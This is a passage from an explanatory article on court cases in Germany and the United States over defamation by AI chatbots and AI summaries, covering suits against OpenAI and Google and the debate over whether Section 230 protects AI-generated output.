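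If other courts adopt this approach, the politician in the example would be in a fairly strong position after sending the chatbot's owner the right release. But Google plans to appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). A regional court in Berlin also took a different view four days after the Munich judgment, when it rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker, the Berlin court thought users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements. Both results could stand because the cases involved different areas of law, but the reasoning is hard to reconcile.

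### Courts in the United States

No American court seems to have made an AI company pay for defamation by a chatbot. OpenAI won the best-known early case in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about him, which the journalist didn't believe. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the Georgia court relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors and on ChatGPT's warnings, which meant that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact.

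Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case on its facts. It says that Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and cited sources that did not say so. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes one customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had shown. The company claims $24.7 million in losses for 2024. Google said that it had acted quickly to fix the problem, but PPC Land notes that a search in November 2025 still produced the false report. In January 2026 a federal judge, without ruling on the merits, sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

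The activist Robby Starbuck has sued Meta and Google over statements by their AI. He dropped his case against Meta, whose chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). His case against Google continues in Delaware. The suit lists 22 statements by Google's AI from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't argue that the statements were true.

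Judge Adams refused in July to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's account is correct and asks only whether he could possibly win, so the ruling is far from a finding of liability. Google relied on its warnings to users, as OpenAI had in Georgia, but Adams did not yet have evidence of which warnings those users had seen. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require readers to have believed a false statement.

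Starbuck will later have to meet a harder test, "actual malice", because he accepts for now that he is a public figure. He must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. For a company, this must be proved about the people responsible for the publication, and a chatbot's answer may have had no such person. His most unusual evidence is output in which Google's AI supposedly admitted to an engineered bias against him, which Calvert (2026) discusses in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Google says his prompts produced the admission. His better argument is probably that he sent Google's lawyers two notices before any of the 22 statements appeared, and nobody acted on them. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* similarly predicts that courts will look for fault in how a company designed or deployed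 a model, or in its failure to fix errors after notice. This is close to the philosophers' reply to Matthias, which also places the fault in earlier human choices.

### The dispute over Section 230

American platforms usually have a strong defence against legal claims over their users' posts. Under Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, a service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta. It is disputed whether this defence also covers what a company's chatbot writes, because those words may not come from "another" provider.

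Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it doesn't protect chatbot companies, according to Reason, because they are themselves providing the information. The opposing argument is that a chatbot summarising websites is much like a search engine showing extracts from them. This argument is stronger for a faithful summary than for an invented accusation, which no website provided. The Daily Journal reported that no court had explicitly extended the protection to AI output, and companies have been slow to ask for it. Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit didn't rely on Section 230.

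Recent rulings have mostly gone against the platforms, though at early stages. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds courts more reluctant to dismiss cases in which a platform's AI tools allegedly helped create the unlawful content. In one such case, a California federal court suggested in March 2026 that a platform might lose Section 230 protection for advertisements made with its own AI (Katten, *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*, 2026). In August a federal appeals court ruled that a platform can't appeal immediately when a judge denies it immunity. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will now have to fight long and expensive cases. Congress could settle the matter by changing the law, and a 2023 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have excluded generative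 AI from the protection (Fortune, 2025).

X's protection under Section 230 could depend on who or what wrote a Community Note, even if the wording is identical. If a volunteer wrote the false note about inflation, X has a strong claim to protection because the words came from a user. That claim is slightly less certain if an outside developer's AI wrote the note. It may be weaker still if X's own Community Writer did, because the words came from X's software and volunteers only approved them. Community Writer now produces more than half of the successful notes, so the difference could matter a good deal.

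### Nobody has sued over the inflation verdict

These cases all concern damaging statements that an AI produced about a person or organisation. None established what happens when a program checks someone's claim and gets the verdict wrong. The verdict "False: the rate was 7%" implies that the politician made a mistake, which may not harm a reputation enough for a lawsuit. "The politician lied about inflation" is much riskier legally for whoever publishes it, even though the program made the same error.

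A court would also have to decide whether a verdict is a fact or an opinion. In 2022 a federal court in California dismissed a suit by the journalist John Stossel over labels that human fact-checkers had put on his Facebook videos, partly because it regarded the labels as opinion. The Munich court also treated part of Google's summary as opinion, but prohibited that part because it rested on a false factual claim. It gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and no person held it. On that reasoning, it could be unlawful for a chatbot to call a claim "misleading" even if a journalist could lawfully do so on the same evidence.

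The biggest gap in these cases is that none of them tested human review. In Hamburg, Munich and Delaware, the AI's words went straight to readers, so no court had to decide whether an editor's approval, or the ratings of ten volunteers, would have changed who was liable. Approval might help a newsroom show that it took care. In an American case about a public figure, it could also help the politician. If an editor approved the verdict after seeing the April release, the politician can try to prove that the editor knew the verdict was wrong.
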